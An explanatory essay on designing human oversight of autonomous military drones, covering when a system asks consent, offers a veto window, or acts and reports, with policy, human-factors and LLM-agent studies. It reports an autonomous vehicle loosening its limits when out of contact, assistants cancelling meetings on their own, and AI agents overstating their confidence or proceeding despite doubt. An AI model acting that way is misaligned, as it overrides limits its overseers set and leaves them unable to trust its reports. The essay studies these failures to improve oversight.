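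Under the governability principle in NATO's 2021 AI strategy, systems should allow appropriate human-machine interaction, and people should be able to disengage or deactivate them when they behave in unintended ways. The US directive includes a similar principle. Australia told the UN talks in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control" that covers design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and evaluation after the attack. Under that approach, a request for permission at the moment of attack is one of many controls and perhaps not a necessary one.

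China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2018, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost no weapons. One criterion was that nobody could shut the weapon down once it had started, so any weapon with a working off switch would fall outside the ban, even if it never asked its operator anything. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls the Chinese criteria technologically and logically implausible.

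| Policy | Who must be asked, and when | Who must be told, and when |
|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | The operator, if a weapon can't keep to the intended limits and is to continue | The operator, through feedback on status |
| US targeting doctrine (April 2026), as reported | For actions that AI initiates, nobody beforehand | A human monitor, at an unspecified time |
| British policy (2022) | Depends on context; possibly nobody after launch | A supervisor, where control is in real time |
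| NATO strategy (2021) | Unspecified | Unspecified, though someone must be able to notice and stop unintended behaviour |
| Australian system of control (2019) | The people who approve the weapon and order its use, mostly before an attack | Those people again, when they evaluate the attack |

Only the US directive links asking the operator to an event that a machine could detect. The other policies mostly identify who is responsible, and leave the people who design and command each system to decide when it should ask.

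### Mission command

Armies have long had to decide when human subordinates should ask permission. Many Western forces use mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risk they will accept, and lets subordinates choose the means. The practice goes back about 150 years to the Prussian Army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*. Hepworth and colleagues note that NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command, though member countries apply it quite differently.

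Australian doctrine describes the commander's intent as a clear, concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state, and holds that mission command is impossible without it. Subordinates have a duty to use their initiative within that intent. For example, a patrol leader who finds a bridge down looks for another crossing without radioing for permission to change route.

For the eight drones, an intent might be: "Find any rocket launchers in the valley by 16:00 without crossing the boundary, and bring every drone home." Drone 3 could then choose its own way around the rain. Drone 5 would have a reason to ask, because looking at the vehicles serves the purpose but breaks a limit. The intent doesn't cover whether drone 2 may send the farmyard's position to a battery, so the commander has to decide that separately from the order to find launchers.

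Under mission command, the commander also keeps assessing the situation and subordinates keep reporting, so they must still show what they are doing even when they choose how to do it. Militaries often have a subordinate explain the mission back to the commander before starting, in a "back brief", so that misunderstandings come out early.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship to machines and replace meaningful human control with what they call meaningful human command. A commander would delegate a mission by stating an intent, and the machine would decide how to carry it out within certified limits. Their reasons are mostly practical. Close supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it slows down a system that the military bought partly for its speed. It also fits poorly with how armed forces assign responsibility, which is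 through command.

Hepworth and colleagues took the phrase "advance control directives" from Devitt, who proposed them in 2023 and modelled them on the instructions that patients leave about their future medical care. Devitt's version suits drone 7 well, because someone decides, while there is still time to think, which actions the machine may take in each of a range of situations. Hepworth and colleagues give the machine more discretion, because it has to interpret an intent rather than follow an instruction.

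The contrast with meaningful human control is smaller than the new name suggests. Hepworth and colleagues associate control with micro-management, but their definition of it doesn't require remote steering. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing already allow a drone to act within limits that an informed officer chose before takeoff. The older theory is stricter about responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is always a chain of responsibility, because human decisions always lead to a weapon's deployment. Even if they are right, tracing would fail if everyone in that chain had misunderstood the software.

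An invented casualty evacuation illustrates the idea. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft can't get through, and the commander sends the soldier to hospital on an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one and tells the vehicle to report at once if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and to notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a deviation adds more than 5% to the journey time.

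On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down, which causes a delay of 2 or 3%, and sends a short message. This is a sensible way to handle a small delay, because the commander only has to glance at a notification. Drone 3 could report its detour the same way.

Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour around it adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message asking for guidance, but it has entered a dead zone and the message fails. It takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves.

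Carrying on was probably right with a wounded soldier on board, but it is worrying as a general model. The vehicle relaxed its limit when nobody could answer, and it was already on the detour when the approval arrived, so the commander only accepted a decision that had already been made. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as disciplined initiative. An armed drone that loosened its limits on targets whenever it lost contact would be doing what the 2012 directive told designers to prevent, and an enemy could trigger that change at will by jamming its communications.

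The problem lies partly in the commander's order, because "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean "tell me and carry on" or "ask me and wait". A human sergeant would probably guess from experience which was meant, but a machine needs the order to state which meaning applies, how long to wait, and what to do if no answer comes.

### Which parts a machine can meet

In 2020 Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army, assessed how far the principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. Bunker concluded that machines could accept risk, in the sense of calculating it and acting on the result, but could not take part in mutual trust. For shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, Bunker answered "yes and no". Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to yes, with qualifications on understanding and initiative.

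They agree with Bunker that a commander can come to trust a vehicle by watching it perform reliably, but the vehicle cannot trust the commander in return. This may not matter much for many tasks. Mutual trust encourages a human subordinate to take sensible risks, knowing that the commander will back them, whereas a machine's tolerance for risk can be set directly. The commander's trust does need to match the vehicle's performance. An operator who trusts a drone too much misses its errors, and one who trusts it too little ends up doing its work by hand.

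People can also misread a machine's behaviour. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its programming gives extra weight to a familiar beacon. The soldiers decide that it has a favourite human and start treating it like the platoon's dog. Their mistake is harmless, but an operator who thinks drone 2 is "being careful" when it pauses over a target may be making the same one.

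Shared understanding is the most doubtful of the upgrades. By this term, Hepworth and colleagues mean a working model of the mission, its goals and its limits, and they don't claim that the machine understands as a person does. This is a reasonable requirement, and current AI models can restate an order and plan from it. But much of the support for the upgrade comes from the evacuation story, whose writers decided that the vehicle would understand its orders. Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and that nobody has settled how to define or measure it in the machine.

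A back brief can catch some misunderstandings in the meantime. Before takeoff, drone 2 would list what it will report, what it will ask about and what it will do if its link fails, and the officer would correct the list. A drone could list all this correctly and still mistake pipes for rockets, so it also needs a field test with the trailer parked in the farmyard.

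## Choosing whether the system asks first, waits for a veto, or acts and reports

Designers have to decide what drone 2 will ask about before it can list those things. For each action, they choose whether the drone asks for consent, gives the operator time to veto, or acts first and reports afterwards (levels 5, 6 and 7 on Sheridan's scale).

### Sorting the actions

The procedure starts with a list of the system's actions. Each entry should be specific, such as "send a position to the battery". "Target handling" is too broad, because it covers both taking a photograph and starting an attack. The designer then answers four questions about each action:

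1. How bad would a mistake be? The worst plausible mistake matters more than the usual one.
2. Can the operator undo it in time? This depends on how soon the operator would notice, and on how awkward the controls are. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, cites a study in which more than 75% of the problems that pilots reported with overriding automation came from reprogramming it, not from taking manual control.
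3. How long can the action wait before the delay does harm? The operator may need half a minute just to finish something else.
4. Does the operator know something that the system doesn't, or have a way to find out? If not, there is little point in asking.

An action needs the operator's consent if a mistake would do serious and permanent harm, the action can wait, and the operator can improve the decision. If a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse, the system can act and report.

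A veto window suits a narrower group of actions. These actions can't wait indefinitely, the operator could realistically spot a mistake within the window, and they should go ahead even if the operator is looking elsewhere. Designers can easily forget the last condition because they tend to picture an operator who is watching.

Some actions fit none of these options. If a mistake would be grave and the system has only seconds to act, the operator can't usefully approve or veto the action. Somebody must either set limits beforehand within which the system may act or deny it the authority to take the action at all. If the action can wait but the operator has no information that the software lacks, the request should go to somebody who knows more, or the operator should get more information, perhaps by sending drone 4 to look from another angle.

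The table sorts the four events from the valley. The lost link takes up two rows because it leads to two separate actions.

| Action | Worst plausible mistake | Can the operator undo it? | What the operator may know | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 3 flies around the rain | A few wasted minutes | Yes | Usually nothing extra | Act and report |
| Drone 5 crosses its boundary | Collision, or fire from another unit | Not after a collision | Who else is using that area | Consent; with no answer, it stays inside |
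| Drone 7 flies home without a link | Collision on the way | No, the drone is out of reach | Irrelevant, since no message gets through | Instruction set before takeoff; the ground station notifies the operator |
| The ground station sends drone 6 to search drone 7's area | Drone 6's own area goes unsearched for a while | Yes, at the cost of some flying time | Which area matters more | Veto window of 60 seconds |
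| Drone 2 sends the farmyard's position to the battery | Civilian deaths | Only until the battery fires | Other reports about the farm; what the picture really shows | Consent; with no answer, it sends nothing and keeps watching |

A veto window is slightly better for drone 6 than acting and reporting, though the choice is debatable. The drone would abandon a half-finished search, and the operator may know at once that the new task isn't worth that. The ground station could instead send the drone and report it, since the operator can call it back.

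The farmyard case is harder than it looks in the table. If the launcher is real, it may drive away while drone 2 waits and later kill people. A veto window would limit the wait, but if the operator is busy looking for drone 7, their silence is not evidence of what is in the farmyard.

### What consent catches and what it misses

Consent protects the farm only if the operator can recognise a bad proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Each pilot flew eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed, and every scenario contained a conflict that gave them a reason to refuse or step in.

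The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. Olson and Sarter (1999) had described two kinds of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, as when a clearance tells the crew to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the instruction in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want. Pilots were particularly bad at spotting implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss them when the automation did *more* than they expected.

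Olson attributes this to how pilots monitor automated cockpits. They check particular indications to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect, so they can easily overlook an extra action. For example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the approach. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but it is wrong if the new runway is parallel to the old one. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they had no reason to look for it.

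The same thing could happen to drone 5. The operator checks that no other unit is using the 400 metres beyond the boundary and says yes. The drone crosses, but it also drops to 100 metres, where friendly helicopters are flying, to see under the trees. The operator's informed consent covered the crossing but not the descent.

Making operators more suspicious may not solve the problem. Olson's (1999) dissertation on the same subject, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. The second result is surprising because one would expect distrustful pilots to check more carefully. Olson attributes the misses to pilots' inability to predict what the automation would do and to its poor feedback about its goals and actions, which telling operators to be careful would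 not fix.

These experiments tested pilots only under management by consent, so they don't show that another arrangement would do better. In Olson and Sarter's survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies*, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical.

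The shift for less critical tasks is consistent with the sorting procedure. The shift under high workload is understandable but risky, because a busy operator is less likely to notice an exception. The same survey found that 78.2% of the pilots had been surprised by automation at some point, which is a concern for any supervisor who relies on noticing when something looks wrong.

### Why the supervisor by exception is trapped

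To study what stepping in involves, Dekker and Woods gathered four experienced air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a mock radar display. The group worked under the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio near two crossing streams of traffic, just after reporting a climb. Nobody knew its altitude, or whether it would land nearby or continue to its home base.

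One controller wanted to take direct control of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart, but another objected that this would be "a mad scramble". Making every pilot announce each manoeuvre would give the controller too many messages to handle. Controlling only the leading aircraft would mix directed and undirected traffic, which might make things worse. A general warning was little use because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. The group agreed on none of these plans, and one controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything.

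Dekker and Woods conclude that management by exception puts the supervisor in a double bind. A controller who intervenes early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so must restrict many of them on little evidence, while one who waits knows more but has time to redirect only a few and must take over as the situation worsens. They doubt that training can remove the problem. After an early intervention, it is also hard to tell whether it was necessary, so controllers may gradually start to intervene later, until a close call frightens them into intervening early again.

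The study was small and qualitative, and a group discussing a problem differs from one controller at a screen. But the participants couldn't settle on a plan even without a hard time limit, and an operator with eight drones would have less time and nobody to consult.

In one situation, the controllers thought that telling aircraft where *not* to go was sufficient and easier than giving each one a route. A drone operator could likewise close one square of the map to all eight drones with a single command.

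### Why a fixed alarm doesn't free the supervisor

An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but whether the operator should step in depends on how well the system is handling it. Suppose a headwind drains drone 3's battery faster than planned, and the ground station sounds an alarm when the charge falls to 25%. The drain is an anomaly, but it becomes an exception only if drone 3 is handling it badly. The operator needn't do anything if the drone has already turned for home and is two minutes away, but 25% may be too late if it is still searching at the far end of the valley.

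The alarm sounds at the same moment in both cases because it compares one measurement with one number. To judge how well the drone is doing, the software would also need to consider the drone's plan, the wind and the other aircraft in the way. Comparing the remaining charge with the charge needed to get home would be an improvement, but it would still cover only a failure that somebody had predicted.

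Olson describes an accident in which an autopilot masked an exception by compensating for it for a while. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost an engine off San Francisco, and as it slowed, the autopilot had to apply more and more force to keep the wings level. The indications of that effort were hard to read. When the crew switched the autopilot off, they were surprised by how much force they needed to hold the aircraft level. It lost 30,000 feet before they recovered it. An alarm set to a fixed angle of bank would not have sounded while the wings were level, even though the autopilot was nearing the limit of its ability to keep them level.

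Dekker and Woods therefore want the machine to report that a task is getting harder before abandoning it. Drone 3 might report that it has made three detours in ten minutes and has four minutes of flying time to spare. The operator could then ask a question or make a small correction, which is much easier than taking over an aircraft in trouble.

### Comparisons with simulated drones

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, consent and exception in a simulation with up to four drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that consent had the best results for performance, trust and situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next).

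It is less clear whether that result held up. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues as further support for consent, but Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write that it found no difference. Cummings is the first author of both accounts, so it would be unwise to rely on the 2004 study either way.

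Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment, in which 12 people each supervised four simulated armed drones. It had four levels of help, with three people at each:

- a text table of the schedule
- a colour-coded timeline
- a timeline that also predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule, which Cummings and Mitchell treat as closest to consent
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each step

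Each participant flew two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. In the quieter session, the level of help made no significant difference to scores. In the busier one, people with the consent-like version scored significantly worse than everyone else, while those with the veto version did about as well as those with the plain table and timeline.

Much of the trouble seems to have come from the advice itself, so this result is weaker evidence against consent than it looks. The software highlighted possible bottlenecks 10 or 15 minutes ahead as prominently as near-certain ones in the next five minutes. Participants kept asking for schedule changes to avoid them, which added to their work. A system that asks permission to send a single farmyard report wouldn't necessarily have this effect.

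The experiment also counted attacks on the wrong targets. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by chat message. The firing software checked only that the drone was armed, in the right place and within the right time, so the operator had to work out which drone the message affected and stop that drone. The fourth sorting question applies here because the operator had information about the target that the system lacked.

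Participants destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busy session. Those with the veto version destroyed more wrong targets than those with the timeline or the consent-like version, and Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias was the cause. That is plausible, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People using the plain table also made more of these errors, even though they had no automatic firing to rely on.

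Patriot missile shootdowns during the Iraq war give a stronger reason to worry about veto windows. US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that the Patriot would fire unless its crew vetoed the engagement within about 15 seconds. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training on a very complex system. Even if 15 seconds was enough to press a button, it left very little time to work out that the display was wrong.

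Asking first can also become a weaker safeguard if operators start approving out of habit. In a 2006 experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, described by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, operators approved or rejected plans from groups of four to eight armed drones. The plans were usually right, and the operators got used to accepting them automatically. At the higher levels of automation, the drones killed more things that weren't targets.

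These comparisons are old as well as small. Modern software probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, but that doesn't make the operator better at catching the rest. Recent work has moved towards larger teams. *GURU* (2026), a design that includes supervision of aircraft teams, would have the operator set the mission's intent and constraints, handle exceptions and authorise actions, because one person can't choose routes for every aircraft in turn. This division of work is sensible, but it rests on the operator's limited attention and doesn't test consent against exception. It also leaves the operator handling exceptions, with all the difficulties that Dekker and Woods found.

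### Levels that change during the mission

Having to approve actions burdens a busy operator, and full automation makes an operator with little to do less attentive. Some designs therefore change the level of automation during the mission. Engineers call this adaptive automation if the system makes the change, and adaptable automation if the operator does.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of US Air Force experiments. In one, the software gave participants more help with analysing images when their performance across five kinds of task dropped, and less when it recovered. Participants preferred this to a fixed level of help, and did better on the images and on other tasks. But the software tended to raise the level of help and keep it high, which makes complacency more likely. The researchers then made it easier for the level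 to come down, and participants still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) changed the level of automation according to performance for one group and according to elapsed time for another. The two groups did not differ significantly, so it isn't clear that responding to performance helped. Perhaps any change in level makes people more alert. With 24 participants, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest difference.

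Operators who set the level themselves were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the screen but slightly slower with the images, since managing the level is extra work. Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, at which they had to act only to veto a recommendation. Less extraverted ones chose a level that required their consent. That may be harmless for sorting images, but whether a farmyard report waits for approval shouldn't depend on how extraverted the operator is.

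The greater danger is that the operator loses track of which level applies. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to enter a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. Olson cites this as a mode error, in which an action that would be right in one mode is disastrous in another.

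Switching from consent to a veto window makes this kind of error more likely, because the operator's silence used to withhold approval and now grants it. Suppose that at 14:10 drone 2 needs the operator's approval to act. At 14:20 the system detects that the operator is overloaded and switches to a 30-second veto window. The operator sees the farmyard request and decides to come back to it after finding drone 7, without realizing that it will be approved if they don't respond within 30 seconds.

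A deadline can have the same effect. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a defence system that shoots down an incoming missile by itself once a time limit expires. This may well be right when the missile is seconds away, but a request that becomes permission when time runs out is a veto window, and the specification should label it as one.

Ruff and Calhoun found signs of mode errors even when the level of automation didn't change partway through. Participants assigned jobs to drones and then planned the routes, and they worked faster when both steps had similar levels of automation than when only one was highly automated. This is a drawback for the sorting procedure, which deliberately gives one drone several levels. The best compromise is probably to keep the same level for every step of a single job and mark the exceptions with a rule that a tired person can remember, such as "nothing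 goes to a weapon without a yes".

When the operator is busy, the system may reasonably take over routine work such as choosing detours or arranging images. But only a named person should be able to remove a consent requirement from a grave action, and only by a deliberate command. The change should never apply to a request that is already waiting.

### Which choice the evidence favours

Consent is the best choice for serious actions that can wait, such as drone 2's report and drone 5's crossing. The 2002 comparison supports it directly, and the 12-person experiment is weaker evidence against it than it appears from the scores. But Olson and Sarter's study of pilots shows that operators need more than permission to refuse. They also need time, and the request has to include everything the system will do, which depends mostly on how someone writes it.

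For routine, reversible actions, the system should act and report, mainly because this keeps approval requests rare enough for the operator to take them seriously. Dekker and Woods' double bind is a strong reason not to rely on this arrangement where the operator would be the only safeguard against a serious failure.

Of the three options, veto windows have the weakest case. They kept performance up in the busy simulation, so they make sense for reversible actions that could do moderate harm. Cummings and Mitchell think management by exception, in which the system acts unless the operator vetoes, may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but more appropriate for reconnaissance. Drone 2's farmyard report should be treated like a weapons release, even though the drone is on a reconnaissance mission.

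None of the three arrangements can make up for a bad detector. If drone 2 proposes forty launchers an hour and thirty-nine are farm equipment, asking first will exhaust the operator, waiting for a veto will let some of the false targets through, and acting first will send all of them to the battery.

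## Calculating when a question is worth its cost

A designer can sort actions by how serious and how reversible a mistake would be. This settles cases like drone 3's detour, but many actions fall in between. For those, the designer can estimate how much loss a question is likely to prevent and compare it with the loss that asking would cause. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the chance that the machine is wrong.

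### The rule

Suppose drone 4's software concludes that the drone's camera has failed and plans to send the drone home for a replacement. The drone can leave immediately or first ask the operator, who can look at the camera's picture. The values below are invented, and losses are measured in minutes of search time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for drone 4 |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the planned action is wrong | Varies |
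| L | Loss if the drone carries out a wrong action | 100, for a pointless trip home and back |
| d | Chance that the operator catches the error | 0.8 |
| f | Chance that the operator rejects a right action | 0.05 |
| G | Loss from that rejection | 10, for useless filming until the fault becomes obvious |
| C | Cost of the delay and the operator's attention | 1.5 |

If the drone leaves without asking, its expected loss (the average over many such cases) is p·L. If it asks, the operator may miss an error, which adds p·(1 − d)·L, or reject a sound plan, which adds (1 − p)·f·G. The question also costs C, whatever the answer. Asking pays when these three amounts together come to less than p·L, which simplifies to:

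**p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·G + C**

The left side is the loss that the operator is likely to prevent, and the right side is the price of involving the operator. Solving for p gives the threshold above which the drone should ask:

**p = (f·G + C) / (d·L + f·G)**

For drone 4, the threshold is 2 divided by 80.5, or about 2.5%. The drone should ask if the chance that it is wrong about its camera is higher than that.

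The rule assumes that rejecting a wrong action loses no time. This is true of the camera, because drone 4 keeps searching. Even if such a rejection lost 10 minutes, the threshold would rise only to about 2.8%. The rule also assumes that C is fixed, which is less accurate, because C is higher when the operator is already dealing with three other questions.

### Why asking too often makes each question worth less

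The threshold depends heavily on d. If an overloaded operator catches only 30% of errors, the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 6.6%. The table shows the expected losses when drone 4 has a 5% chance of being wrong.

| Expected loss, in minutes | Fresh operator | Overloaded operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Without asking** | **5.0** | **5.0** |
| Errors the operator misses | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Right plans the operator rejects | 0.5 | 0.5 |
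| The question itself | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **With asking** | **3.0** | **5.5** |

A question that saves two minutes when the operator is fresh wastes half a minute when the operator is overloaded. Frequent questions help cause that overload, so each trivial request lowers the value of the next one. A question that is worth asking on its own can therefore still be a mistake if it uses up attention the operator will need for the farmyard request ten minutes later.

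*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds this effect into a method for dividing cases between an AI and a human expert. The expert's accuracy rises at first with practice and then falls with fatigue. Because each case sent to the expert affects their accuracy on later ones, the software has to plan the whole sequence and can't judge each case separately.

C also changes when several machines share one person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that each lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask the human, or do other work. They proved that no method of scoring each task separately can always identify which question the human should answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If only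 A and B are waiting, the human should answer A first. If a third task that only the human can resolve is also waiting, the human should answer B first while A's agent searches.

Agents that ignored the queue tended to ask too often and search too little. A method, which accounted for how much each pair of tasks delayed each other, cut costs by 18 to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. Drone 5 could ask about its boundary early and keep searching inside it, then withdraw the question if the vehicles drove into the open. The model assumes that the human's answers are always correct, so it leaves out wrong answers, which are the main problem with an overloaded operator.

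### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The basic idea comes from office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from an email the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The expected values of doing nothing, asking the user, and opening the calendar each change linearly with that probability, and the lines cross at two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and opened the calendar above the upper one.

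The formula for drone 4 leaves out the option of dropping the plan and continuing to film, which loses G if the camera really has failed. With a fresh operator, dropping the plan is better than asking once p exceeds about 27%, so the drone should ask only if p is between 2.5% and 27%. With the overloaded operator, the range shrinks to between 6.6% and 10%. Outside the range, the drone should decide for itself whether to leave or stay.

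Horvitz also let the thresholds vary with the user's attention. An unwanted action is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the program should require a higher probability that the user wants the action before it acts. If the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut treated the silence as a no, apologised and disappeared. How long it waited depended on how likely the user was to want its help.

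### Handing a decision over and taking it back

Treating silence as a no can also cause problems when other people are waiting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. An early version asked its user for a decision and waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided by itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the five minutes passed. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

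The researchers replaced the fixed limit with planned sequences. In their notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then returns the decision to the agent. Other sequences include steps that buy time, such as a single longer postponement. If r is the chance of an answer within the limit, the value of H(5)A is roughly:

**r × (value of the human's decision − cost of the wait) + (1 − r) × (value of the agent's decision − cost of the full wait)**

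The software compared such sequences and chose the best. The fixed limit had failed because it returned the decision to the assistant even when the assistant was likely to choose badly. If the second half of the sum is very bad, the sequence should delay the decision or end in a harmless action. Drone 5 might ask, search another part of its area, and ask again. Drone 2's sequence should never end with the drone deciding to send the report.

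### Asking when several options stay plausible

A later approach doesn't need a trustworthy estimate of p. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's raw scores into a shortlist with a known chance of containing the right answer. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model:

1. The model lists several possible next steps, plus "an option not listed here", and scores each one.
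2. Beforehand, the researchers mark the right option in 400 example situations and record the score that the model gave it.
3. They set a cut-off that the right option passes in a chosen share of the examples, such as 85%.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that passes the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks.

If "launcher" and "trailer" both passed, drone 2 would ask. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked, but it asked in 67% of trials. With a weaker language model, tested without the physical robot, the method still met its target but asked for help 86% of the time. Asking more often when the model is weaker is good behaviour for a safeguard, but an operator with eight drones couldn't keep up with that many questions.

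The method does not account for L. A drone choosing between two harmless routes around the rain would ask a question as readily as one deciding whether an object is a launcher or a trailer, unless the designer set a different confidence level for each kind of action. The guarantee is also an average over many situations, so a drone could meet an 85% target while usually being wrong about farmyards, if it were nearly always right about open fields.

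### When the machine is confidently wrong

Conformal prediction works only if new situations resemble the examples used to set the cut-off. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on familiar data but failed when the mix of diagnoses changed. Military software that uses it might work well in a desert and badly in a valley full of farm machinery. An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose, for example by putting out decoys.

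One partial remedy is to use a more robust version of the method, such as the one in *When Environments Shift* (2026), which restores the guarantee, but only for changes up to a size specified beforehand. Another is to have software detect when conditions have changed and ask the operator more often from then on. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), two such detectors detected a change in every task in the COVID-19 data, but they couldn't distinguish the tasks in which the predictions failed catastrophically from those in which they held up. A drone that relied on them might therefore ask far too often after a harmless change of season.

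Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, tested methods for deciding when a robot arm in a toy kitchen should ask for help. In familiar conditions, a conformal method caught about 82% of the steps at which the robot needed help, but only about a third of its requests were justified. A small model trained on step-by-step human labels caught nearly as many, and 80% of its requests were justified. Both methods got worse when the objects and their positions changed. The conformal method's overall accuracy was already near chance in familiar conditions, so those changes don't fully explain its poor performance.

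The formula requires p to be calibrated, meaning that when a system puts its chance of error at 10%, it should be wrong about 10% of the time. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studied a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through. In the simplest case, the small model should hand over the task when its own chance of error exceeds the larger model's chance of error plus the cost of asking divided by L. Shaikh proved a limit on the extra cost that depends on how badly calibrated the small model's estimate is, and argues that better calibration helps more than a cleverer decision rule. The helper in this study is another model rather than a tired person, but the point about calibration also applies to a human operator.

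AI agents estimated p very poorly in an early 2026 test. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave three language models 100 programming tasks and asked them to predict whether the finished work was correct.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

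Gemini's estimates of its chance of success were even higher before it started work, averaging 99%. With drone 4's threshold of 2.5%, an agent reporting a 1% chance of error would act without asking, and Gemini would have failed 78% of the time. Telling the models to look for faults, instead of asking them whether the work was correct, reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

A designer can correct inflated confidence by comparing past estimates with results. If a drone has been wrong in 20% of the cases where it claimed 95% confidence, the designer uses 20% as its chance of error in such cases, not 5%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but can't serve as a probability without this correction. The correction only works well if the agent is usually more confident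 when it is right than when it is wrong. Kaddour and colleagues found that the models were nearly as confident in their failures as in their successes. Correcting such scores would give almost every case the same p, so the agent would ask either nearly always or nearly never.

How well a system ranks its own doubtful cases may matter more to the operator than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

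### Whether language-model agents know when to ask

An agent may also fail to notice that it has anything to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with several essential facts removed or blurred. The agents could recover these facts by asking a simulated human the right questions. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, but its success rate fell from 91% with complete information to 39% when it had to ask. On the programming tasks, every model solved at least two-thirds with complete information, but none exceeded 10% when it had to ask.

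The two GPT models rarely detected that information was missing and proceeded on wrong assumptions. Claude more often identified in its written reasoning that it was stuck, but then submitted an answer anyway. Detecting doubt and acting on it seem to be separate skills, so a specification that requires drone 2 to "estimate its uncertainty" would cover only the first. Training can improve these skills. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and penalised irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including kinds of task it hadn't trained on.

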